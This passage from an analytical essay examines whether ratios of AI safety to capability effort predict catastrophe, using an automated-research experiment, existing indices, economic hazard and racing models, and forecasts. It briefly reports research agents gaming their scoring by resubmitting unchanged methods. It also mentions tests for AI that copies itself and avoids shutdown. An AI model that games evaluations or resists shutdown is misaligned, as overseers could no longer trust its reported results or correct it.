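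Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five safety benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed on each. The method's total score was the geometric mean of these results, and it was zero if there was any benchmark the method didn't improve. They chose this rule so that agents couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on another. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

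For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, which together covered seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. If all five agents ran throughout, they used 32 agent-hours, which would cost about $130 at $4 an hour, excluding the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

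The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

Still, an organisation could use such agents to do far more safety research without hiring anyone, and its staff ratio would stay the same. Its capability teams would surely use agents too, and the ratio would not reflect which side had benefited more.

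Counting agents as researchers would also mean counting work that is hard to check. The experiment used failures that benchmarks can already measure, but much safety research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. People would then be wrongly confident that a system was safe. An index that included agent-hours would count a million hours of such work as an enormous safety effort, even though the work might do more harm than good.

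There is a case for keeping people in the index, though with a narrower purpose. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. If agents do a fraction $p$ of a project and speed that part up by a factor of $k$, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

With $p$ at 90 percent, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however many agents work on it, because people still have to do the other tenth. The number of people who can check safety research may therefore matter more than before, even if the number who carry it out matters less.

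The agents fit better in the compute component. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the compute used for research carried out by AI, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. These shares imply safety-to-capability ratios of about 1 to 16 and 1 to 7. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work that served both purposes equally as capability work. But one week is a small sample, and one large training run could change the share a lot.

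As AI agents take over more research, the index should give more weight to compute and less to staff. Keeping the weights fixed would make it less accurate every year, but changing them could move the index even when no ratio had changed. One solution is to recalculate past years whenever the weights change. That requires compute records from those years, but *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

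### Metaculus's index of forecasts

Two existing indices avoid most of these difficulties because neither is mainly a measure of effort. One is the AGI Readiness Index, which the forecasting platform Metaculus launched in January 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The index combines forecasts on several narrower questions into a number between -100 and 100 for how ready the world will be in 2030 (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*).

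Whoever builds an index chooses the questions and their weights, and decides whether a yes to each question raises or lowers the index. To develop a trial index, Metaculus held a workshop where participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and each proposed three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before. They narrowed these down to eight, and each participant distributed ten points among them. Two questions tied for first place, and neither measures staff, money or compute. One was about laws that would make companies follow their own safety policies and accept outside audits, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

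A formula that fits Hickman's description is

$$I = 100\sum_i w_i\,d_i\,(2p_i-1)$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of a yes to question $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $d_i$ is 1 if a yes is good news and -1 if it is bad. The weights add up to 1. Suppose an index had only the two leading questions, with equal weight. If forecasters gave the incident list an 80 percent chance and the law a 30 percent chance, the index would be 10.

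The index is a weighted average, so good news on one question fully offsets bad news on another. An index of zero could mean that every preparation has a 50% chance of happening, or that half will certainly happen and the other half certainly won't. Hickman doesn't claim much precision for the weights, which she says can even be "vibes-based", and she hopes people will disagree with them. An effort ratio could be added as a question about its value in 2030, if someone agreed to publish the data.

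### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, assign the grades. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

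Reviewers control only part of the weighting, because the domains are always averaged equally. Existential Safety, which covers extreme risks from future systems, has four indicators, while Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, an indicator about a company's plan for controlling very advanced AI counts 2.5 times as much as one about publishing the instructions given to its chatbot. Many people worried about catastrophe would want a much bigger difference.

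The average also lets companies make up for weakness on extreme risks with better grades elsewhere. Six of the nine got an F in Existential Safety. An F is worth zero points, so a geometric mean of the letter grades would give all six an overall score of zero, including Meta, which came fourth with a D+. Someone who thinks good privacy rules can't make up for having no plan to control a dangerous system should prefer the geometric mean. The ordinary average is more useful for distinguishing between companies that all do badly on Existential Safety.

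The index measures effort only indirectly. One indicator covers published research on extreme risks, and another covers support for outside researchers, including funding. The institute also surveys companies about their safety teams, and it criticises xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But none of the 37 indicators measures the share of staff, money or compute that goes to safety, or the ratio of safety work to capability work. A company could therefore triple its capability research and keep its grade if its safety practices stayed the same.

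The OECD recommends testing how much an index's weights matter, but outsiders can't easily do this because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Missing information can also affect the rankings. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. Some of that fall may reflect the missing survey, since the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety.

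## When would the ratio track the risk of catastrophe?

An effort ratio can track the risk of catastrophe only if that risk depends on the balance between safety and capability work, however carefully the ratio is weighted. Nobody can observe that dependence directly, so researchers have modeled how effort affects risk. What an observer could infer from the ratio alone depends on whether a model ties risk to the relative size of the two efforts, the total amount of safety work, or how developers react to each other.

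### A hazard that rises with capability and falls with safety

Let $h$ be the hazard rate, $C$ capability effort and $S$ safety effort in the narrow sense, with both efforts in the same unit. A simple model is

$$h = k\,\frac{C^a}{S^b}$$

Here $k$ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The hazard rises by about $a$ percent when capability effort rises by 1 percent, and falls by about $b$ percent when safety effort rises by 1 percent. The same formula can be rearranged as

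$$h = k\,C^{\,a-b}\left(\frac{C}{S}\right)^{b}$$

The second factor depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. The first depends on the size of the capability effort and drops out only if $a = b$. In that case the ratio determines how the hazard changes over time, but not its level, which also depends on $k$.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and a company has 100 capability researchers and 4 safety researchers. The hazard is $100k/\sqrt{4} = 50k$. If both groups quadruple, to 400 and 16, the ratio of capability to safety researchers stays at 25 to 1, but the hazard doubles to $400k/\sqrt{16} = 100k$. To bring it back to $50k$, the company would need 64 safety researchers, 16 times as many as it started with. If instead $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the same growth would halve the hazard.

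Either exponent could plausibly be larger. Safety research may have diminishing returns while AI systems speed up capability research, which would make $a$ larger. On the other hand, one good safety method can protect every developer who copies it, while rival companies waste capability effort on discovering the same things. Measurements won't soon settle which exponent is larger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

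The formula is also an assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) replaces a similar one with two more cautious versions, in which the hazard rises with consumption. In one, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. In the other, the hazard has an upper limit, so growth adds very little once the hazard is close to it.

### What the growth models find

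Economists have used the same kind of formula to ask whether economic growth makes human extinction more likely. In Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard in year $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \delta\,C_t^{\epsilon}\,H_t^{-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant, $C_t$ is total consumption and $H_t$ is the total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection. The exponents $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ do the work of $a$ and $b$. Each sector employs workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who produce the ideas behind them. New safety ideas arrive at the rate $\dot B = S_b^{\lambda}B^{\phi}$, where $S_b$ is the number of safety scientists and $B$ is the stock of safety ideas. Because $\lambda$ is at most 1, doubling the scientists may less than double their output. Because $\phi$ is below 1, percentage growth in ideas slows down unless the number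 of scientists keeps rising.

Aschenbrenner then fixes the fraction of scientists and workers who work on safety, which fixes the effort ratio. In the long run consumption and safety goods grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at

$$(\epsilon-\beta)(g+n)$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person and $n$ is population growth. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, the hazard falls towards zero and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If $\epsilon$ is larger, the hazard grows without limit. With total growth of 3 percent a year, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it doubles about every 46 years, and with the exponents swapped it halves about every 46 years. The effort ratio is the same in both worlds and never changes.

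A fixed safety share holds the hazard constant only when the exponents are equal. Aschenbrenner calls this equality a "knife-edge" assumption and notes that earlier economic work made it implicitly. A constant hazard still makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

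where $\bar\delta$ is a constant and $A_t$ is the level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume. The fraction they actually consume is $x_t$, and they give up the rest for safety, so the nearest thing to an effort ratio is $(1-x_t)/x_t$. The exponents satisfy $\beta > \alpha > 0$ and $\beta > 1$. If people always gave up the same fraction, the hazard would grow at $\alpha$ times the growth rate of technology. With the paper's illustrative values ($\alpha = 1$ and growth of 2 percent a year), it would double every 35 years at an unchanged ratio.

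In the full model a planner chooses $x_t$, and the hazard first rises and then falls. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner sacrifices none of it for safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner gives up a growing fraction of consumption for safety. The hazard falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly (the parameter $\gamma$ has to exceed 1).

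In the paper's simulation, safety effort is zero for roughly the first hundred years, while the hazard climbs from about 0.02 to 0.18 percent a year. Safety effort then grows and the hazard slowly declines, but it is still above its starting level three centuries later. Any of those later years has both more safety effort and a higher hazard than the first year, because the planner spends on safety in response to danger and wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the sacrifice for existential safety in the real world has likewise only grown as technology has advanced.

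These models can't provide numbers for AI research because they describe whole economies over centuries, measure consumption and technology instead of research budgets, and, in the later model, assume a planner who makes the best choice every year. Their results about scale and response apply more easily to AI research, because neither depends on what the money buys.

Growth models also separate the hazard rate from the total risk over time. If danger comes from *being* at a certain level of technology, moving through the dangerous levels faster reduces exposure to them. The most recent version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Cutting capability effort always raises the ratio of safety to capability effort, but in such a model a deep enough cut also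 increases total risk.

That result assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show what can happen when they don't. Suppose the hazard is technology, which grows as $(1+t)^k$, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$ regardless of technology. If $k$ is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If $k$ is above 1, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster AI research with unchanged safety work seems much closer to this case than to balanced growth, so here the growth models support tracking the relative speed of the two efforts.

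### Accumulated progress and the gap

In both of Gan's new models, danger depends on accumulated progress instead of this year's effort. They follow AI development through a "takeoff period" of 18 months, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Safety knowledge accumulates as in Gan's earlier model, and the hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-Q}$$

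where $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot F$ is the speed at which it improves and $Q$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each further step up in capability.

In the full-speed scenario in *Risk Ceilings*, developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research throughout, so the ratio of safety to capability research stays at 1 to 10 for 18 months. Over that time, the hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, because the models become dangerous faster than safety knowledge accumulates. Gan fitted the scenario to a forecast with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and doesn't present it as an estimate, but the hazard would also rise steeply at a constant ratio under much lower forecasts.

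*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a difference instead of a ratio. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. The firms risk disaster only when the more capable system exceeds the threshold, and the hazard depends on the size of the gap. If capability is 110 and the threshold is 100, the gap is 10. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged but increases the gap to 20.

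In this model the relative speeds determine whether the gap is growing, but not how large it already is. Suppose capability is 12 units below the threshold and gains on it by 0.4 units a month. The firms then have 30 months without any risk, even though capability is growing faster than safety the whole time. The paper also finds that two evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold, but race once they are far above it. Such a race can happen even when safety progresses almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

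### A fixed amount of safety work

Perhaps safety research is more like a construction project, which people have to finish before a certain date. Suppose it takes $W$ researcher-years to learn how to control very advanced AI. If $N$ researchers start today and their number grows at a continuous rate $g$, the work takes

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gW}{N}\right)$$

years. With 10,000 researcher-years of work, 1,100 researchers (roughly McAleese's count for 2025) and growth of 20 percent a year, $g$ is $\ln 1.2$ and $T$ is about 5.4 years. Without growth it would be 9.1 years.

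If dangerous systems arrive in six years, safety researchers finish their work in time. If the systems arrive in five, the researchers have done only 90 percent of the work, which may give little or no protection. Capability effort matters only because it can change the arrival date. If capability spending doubles but a shortage of chips keeps the date at six years, the ratio of safety to capability spending halves but the risk doesn't rise. If someone discovers a better training method that brings the date forward to five years at no extra cost, the safety work won't be finished in time, even though the ratio hasn't changed.

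Capability effort may move the date less than one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that developers' total compute doubles every six months however they use it, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. Halving the share of compute used for capability research then lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 22.1 months. The ratio doubles, but safety researchers gain only about four months.

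Some safety work can't be done in parallel. If researchers have to study one generation of models before they can design the tests for the next, the project can't take less time than its longest chain of such steps. Suppose the chain takes seven years. Doubling the initial staff to 2,200 would double the effort ratio and cut the time for the rest of the work from 5.4 to 3.3 years, but the project would still take seven.

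Diminishing returns have a milder effect. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and today's 1,100 make the same progress as before, the project takes 6.6 years. Doubling the staff shortens it to 5.1 years, saving 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years if progress were proportional to staff.

*Risk Ceilings* contains a version of the fixed-work model that measures work in knowledge instead of labour. A regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, just using the final AI system would carry a hazard about 57 times that high, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. Devoting all compute to safety instead of the usual 5 percent is a twentyfold increase, but it speeds up learning only 2.74 times. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.

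Suppose the regulator can also delay development by no more than a year, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. That leaves 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no division of compute can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. The regulator can't tell from budgets alone whether safety research is that productive.

An extension sketched in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a milder version with no finish line. The chance that a new AI system turns out misaligned is $e^{-r\tau}$, where $\tau$ is how long developers wait before building it and $r$ is a learning rate that rises with investment in safety, with diminishing returns. If $r$ is 0.2 a year and developers wait five years, the chance is 37 percent. Doubling $r$ lowers it to 14 percent, but if competition then halves the wait, the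 chance returns to 37 percent. Because the chance depends on the learning rate multiplied by the wait, a developer in a hurry gains little from a large safety budget.

### Developers who race each other

So far effort has determined danger. In racing models, competition determines how much effort developers put into safety in the first place.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. It then chooses its level of precaution $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus $s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winning team's precaution. Each team also has a level of enmity $e$ towards the others,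 from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its precaution by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. No team wants to change its precaution when the gain equals the cost, which gives

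$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as this is below 1. If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

In this model, the ratio of safety to capability doesn't track the risk of disaster. Average capability is $\mu/2$, so the ratio of precaution to average capability is $2/(en)$, which doesn't depend on $\mu$. For five teams with maximum enmity, the ratio is always 0.4, but the chance of disaster is 80 percent if $\mu$ is 1 and 20 percent if $\mu$ is 4. The risk is lower when $\mu$ is 4 because differences in capability are larger, so a team gains less by cutting corners. The comparison with a ratio of research effort is loose, because teams in the model get their capability by chance and precaution isn't a budget. Still, the model shows that safety and capability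 can fall in proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged, while the danger grows.

An industry average can also mislead, because only the winner's precaution affects the risk. Suppose four teams choose a precaution level of 0.9 and a fifth chooses 0.3 and wins. The average is 0.78, but the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and $\mu = 1.5$, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if no team knows any capabilities, 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and 52 percent if all capabilities are public. With low enmity and small differences in capability, however, public information can be safer than private information. A rule that made companies disclose their capability effort would make the effort ratio easier to calculate, but in this model it could also encourage them to take more risks.

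Other racing models give more support to using the ratio as an indicator of risk. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each one puts a larger share into speed, and the probability of harm rises. A falling safety share therefore indicates greater danger in this case, because competition causes both. In the model, firms may also choose a safer balance when they get more resources, at least if there are only a few firms.

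In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, Gan compares changing the safety share with changing the speed of the race. Three companies that each spend 5 percent of their compute on safety race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising every company's safety share to 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. A shared rule on capability research leaves the safety share at 5 percent but lowers the chance to 4.1 percent and stretches the takeoff period to 69 months.

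The safety share alone would not reveal the better policy, but the ratio of safety to capability effort would. By the model's formula, a 69-month takeoff means capability research gets less than 0.1% of compute, so the ratio would have to rise from 1:10 to more than 50:1. The ratio therefore ranks the three outcomes correctly, which is a point in its favour.

### Developers who trade safety for performance

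Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. AI developers have more reason than most drivers to respond to better safety measures by taking more risk, because they are competing.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. At any time, a developer can have a safer system that does less or a riskier one that does more. Suppose safety researchers discover a method that makes every system safer, and everyone learns of it. A developer could keep its present performance and be safer, or build a more powerful system with about as much risk as before. If its rivals build more powerful systems, it may lose by holding back, so competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

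Better safety methods reduce risk less when developers use them to raise performance, and how far developers can raise it depends on how close they are to the limit of what they can build. Reckless developers are already at that limit, so better safety methods simply reduce risk. Cautious developers have been holding performance back, so they can raise it as safety methods improve. A small safety improvement may therefore help least where developers were already careful. A large enough one leads them to raise performance to the limit, and any improvement beyond that point lowers the risk.

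Better safety methods could even make a disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens in this model only if the methods work at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins.

A related model of two rival states shows how it could happen. In a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let each state wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In their example, deploying the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. With fairly low enmity, the states' behaviour depends on the risk of the powerful version:

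- Below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have, whether they are ahead, behind or level.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is a safer outcome in which a state that is behind waits.
- Above about 20 percent, a state that is ahead can wait too, and when the states are level they deploy only the weaker version.

Suppose research lowers the risk of the powerful version from 21 to 16 percent. Evenly matched states then switch from the version with a 5 percent risk to the one with a 16 percent risk. Further safety improvements reduce the danger, because the states have no more powerful version to switch to. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements start to reduce the danger sooner when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would have taken the risk anyway.

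Risk compensation doesn't even require a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single lab that decides how far to push capability after outsiders have done some safety work. One survival function with the properties described there is $e^{-C/S}$, where $C$ is how capable the AI is or how widely the lab deploys it, and $S$ is the amount of safety work. The lab's expected benefit is

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+v)$$

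where $v$ is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best with $C = S - v$, or with no AI at all if $S$ is below $v$.

Let $v$ be 1. With 2 units of safety work, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 39 percent. With 4 units, it chooses 3, and the risk rises to 53 percent. The post compares this to aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But flying more recklessly has limited benefits, so once aeroplanes were in wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. If the lab can't usefully go beyond a capability of 3, 8 units of safety work lower its risk to 31 percent.

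In this example, the ratio of capability to safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, in step with the risk, whereas a simple count of safety work would be misleading. But $C$ includes how widely the lab deploys its system. If a lab responds to better safety methods by hiring more capability researchers, an effort ratio reflects that. If it instead releases an existing model to more people with fewer restrictions, research effort doesn't change and the ratio understates the danger.

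### How useful is a rough indicator?

The table shows what an observer could infer from the ratio in each model.

| Model | Main assumptions | What the ratio reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard formula | Danger is $kC^a/S^b$ | Changes in the hazard if $a = b$; otherwise the size of the effort matters too |
| Growth with a fixed safety share, from Aschenbrenner | Consumption creates danger and safety goods reduce it | Not whether the hazard rises or falls |
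| Growth with a planner, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Richer people give up more for safety | Partly how rich and endangered people already are |
| Takeoff, from Gan | Safety knowledge accumulates while models become more dangerous | Little about the hazard at a given moment |
| Gap, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Danger depends on how far capability exceeds a safety threshold | At best whether the gap is growing |
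| Fixed work | Researchers have to finish before dangerous systems arrive | Nothing, unless capability effort moves the date |
| Race between teams, from Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's precautions decide the outcome | Rivalry, but not how much cutting corners gains a team |
| Race between firms, from University of Chicago | More competitors put a larger share into speed | Higher risk when competition lowers the safety share |
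| Two rival states, from Stafford and colleagues | States choose between powerful and safer versions | Possibly the wrong direction, if safer methods encourage bolder use |
| One lab, from *Notes on risk compensation* | The lab pushes capability further when it is safer to do so | The risk, if capability includes deployment |

Defenders of the ratio can reply that this sets too high a standard. Body mass index can't distinguish muscle from fat, but doctors still find it useful for deciding whom to examine more closely. An effort ratio could likewise be useful if it helped people decide where to look.

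Several of the models support this reply. In the race between firms, competition both lowers the safety share and raises the risk. In Gan's racing model, the ratio ranks the three outcomes correctly. In the hazard formula, if two companies' capability efforts are the same size and equally dangerous, the company with less safety effort has the higher hazard, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. So the ratio is more reliable for comparing similar companies in the same year than for comparing an industry with itself a decade earlier.

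The fixed-work model supports the reply much less. Under that model, risk depends on how much safety work is left and when dangerous systems will arrive, so the ratio matters only if capability spending brings that date closer. Risk compensation supports the reply only when the ratio reflects how developers respond to safety work, and a ratio of effort often won't.

Whether a change in the ratio over time tracks a change in the hazard depends on the exponents in the hazard formula. Suppose capability effort triples in a year while safety effort doubles, so the ratio worsens. The hazard more than doubles if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, but falls by 13 percent if $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. If safety effort quadruples instead, the ratio improves, but the hazard still rises by 50 percent with the first pair of exponents. With the second pair, it falls by 57 percent. While capability effort is growing,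 a worsening ratio reliably indicates a rising hazard only if $a$ is at least as large as $b$, and an improving ratio reliably indicates a falling hazard only if $b$ is at least as large as $a$.

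## What evidence is there that effort indicators predict risk?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence that an effort ratio predicts risk is indirect. It comes from the questions forecasters ask, what they say would change their minds, how companies respond to danger, and other fields where harm is common enough to measure.

Researchers could try to test the ratio on smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to use, but there are very few companies to compare. Suppose companies with a low safety share have one serious incident a year and companies with a high share have one every two years. With two companies of each kind, three years of records would contain about six incidents in one group and three in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap would take about twelve years to reach twice its standard error. Companies with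 more safety staff may also notice and report more incidents, which would make them look worse.

### What forecasters ask about

Forecasters were asking about effort ratios before anyone had good data on them. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of possible questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, includes one about what fraction of researchers at leading labs will work on safety rather than capabilities in 2026, 2028, 2033 and 2040. It is rated three stars, the highest importance, but is also among the questions that might be unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, for which a council of judges would have to make its best estimate.

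Judges would struggle even with the 2026 question, because Glass.ai counted more than three times as many company safety staff as McAleese did. The list's definition of a leading lab adds to the difficulty, because it could include many smaller companies that neither count covers. A lab qualifies if, in the past two years, it has trained a model with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run up to that time.

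Other questions on the list are about how effort affects risk. One two-star question is how much each extra $100 million spent on safety research would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Knowing the answer, one could convert a change in budget into a change in risk, which isn't possible with the ratio alone.

One three-star question is how much more a year's work by a top 1 percent safety researcher reduces takeover risk than a year's work by a median one. If it reduced risk 20 times as much, a team of one top researcher and nine median ones would do as much as 29 median researchers, but its headcount would still be 10.

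The list includes the possibility that more safety effort increases risk. One of its questions is whether takeover risk rises or falls as more computer science students take a course on AI safety. According to the list, risk could rise if the courses drew more students into AI or added to the hype about it.

One effort ratio on the list looks easier to resolve. It divides the budgets of the American, European and Chinese AI regulators by the operating budgets of leading labs. The question has three stars and is marked as suitable for a forecasting tournament, though the list describes the boundary between suitable and unresolvable questions as "fairly arbitrary". Regulators' budgets are often public, which makes the ratio easier to calculate but not a better guide to risk. The stars show which questions the list's compilers thought important, and nobody has tested these ratings against outcomes.

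Papers are easier to count than researchers. The Metaculus question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covers papers posted to the online archive arXiv from 2021 through 2026. In autumn 2024, the median forecast from 75 forecasters was about 6,970 papers, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 4,657 to 10,220.

A similar question on Metaculus, covering February 2021 to February 2031, had a forecast of about 14,400 papers. Together, the two forecasts imply roughly 1,160 papers a year through 2026 and 1,800 a year after that. The comparison is rough because different people may have answered the two questions.

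The count uses a broad definition of safety, so a paper explaining why a program flagged an X-ray could qualify, although it has little to do with catastrophe. The question also has no total for capability papers to compare with. Using the platform's forecast of 49,800 papers on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) from late 2020 to the start of 2031 would give about 3.5 reinforcement learning papers for each safety paper, a far more even balance than any of the ratios in dollars. But reinforcement learning is only one part of capability research, and some papers belong in both categories. Even if the safety forecast proves accurate, that won't show whether the number of papers predicts danger.

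### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative particular indicators would be about AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting on short-range questions.

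In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic initially gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant initially gave 25 percent. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument, the medians were 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned participants.

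The participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might change these forecasts. For 37 of them, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

From these answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much the answer would change someone's forecast on average. A formula that reproduces their worked example is

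$$V = P(c)\,D(p_1,p) + \left(1-P(c)\right)D(p_0,p)$$

where

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of the event, and $p$ is the current forecast of catastrophe, which becomes $p_1$ if the event happens and $p_0$ if it doesn't. The function $D$ measures the size of a change in forecast. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would provide the maximum possible value, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, so each question's value is expressed as a percentage of that.

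For example, suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance. An event with a 35 percent chance would raise that forecast to 28 percent if it happened and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. A question about that event would have about 2 percent of the maximum value, which was enough to rank near the top for the concerned group.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. In the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the two disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of that gap.

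None of the 37 questions has a short title that mentions safety staff, spending or compute. The table shows some of the questions closest to the subject, with each group's median forecast of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The value of information is each group's median percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Concerned: if yes / if no | Concerned: value | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Sceptics: value |
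|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers changing minds | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Alignment solution | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| METR finds dangerous abilities | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Reduction in AI investment | 10% / 25.8% | 0.67% | 0.05% / 0.11% | 0.01% |
| AI regulation | 18% / 27.8% | 0.44% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Required testing | 21% / 21% | 0.00% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |

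The question about AI investment comes closest to testing an effort ratio. It ranked eighth of 37 for the concerned group and eighteenth for the sceptics by median value of information (before conversion to percentages). A fall in AI investment would improve the ratio if safety budgets held steady. Given such a fall, the median concerned participant's forecast would be 10 percent instead of about 26 percent. But investors might pull out because AI had turned out less powerful than they hoped. Participants could then be less worried about AI without having any view on the balance between safety and capability.

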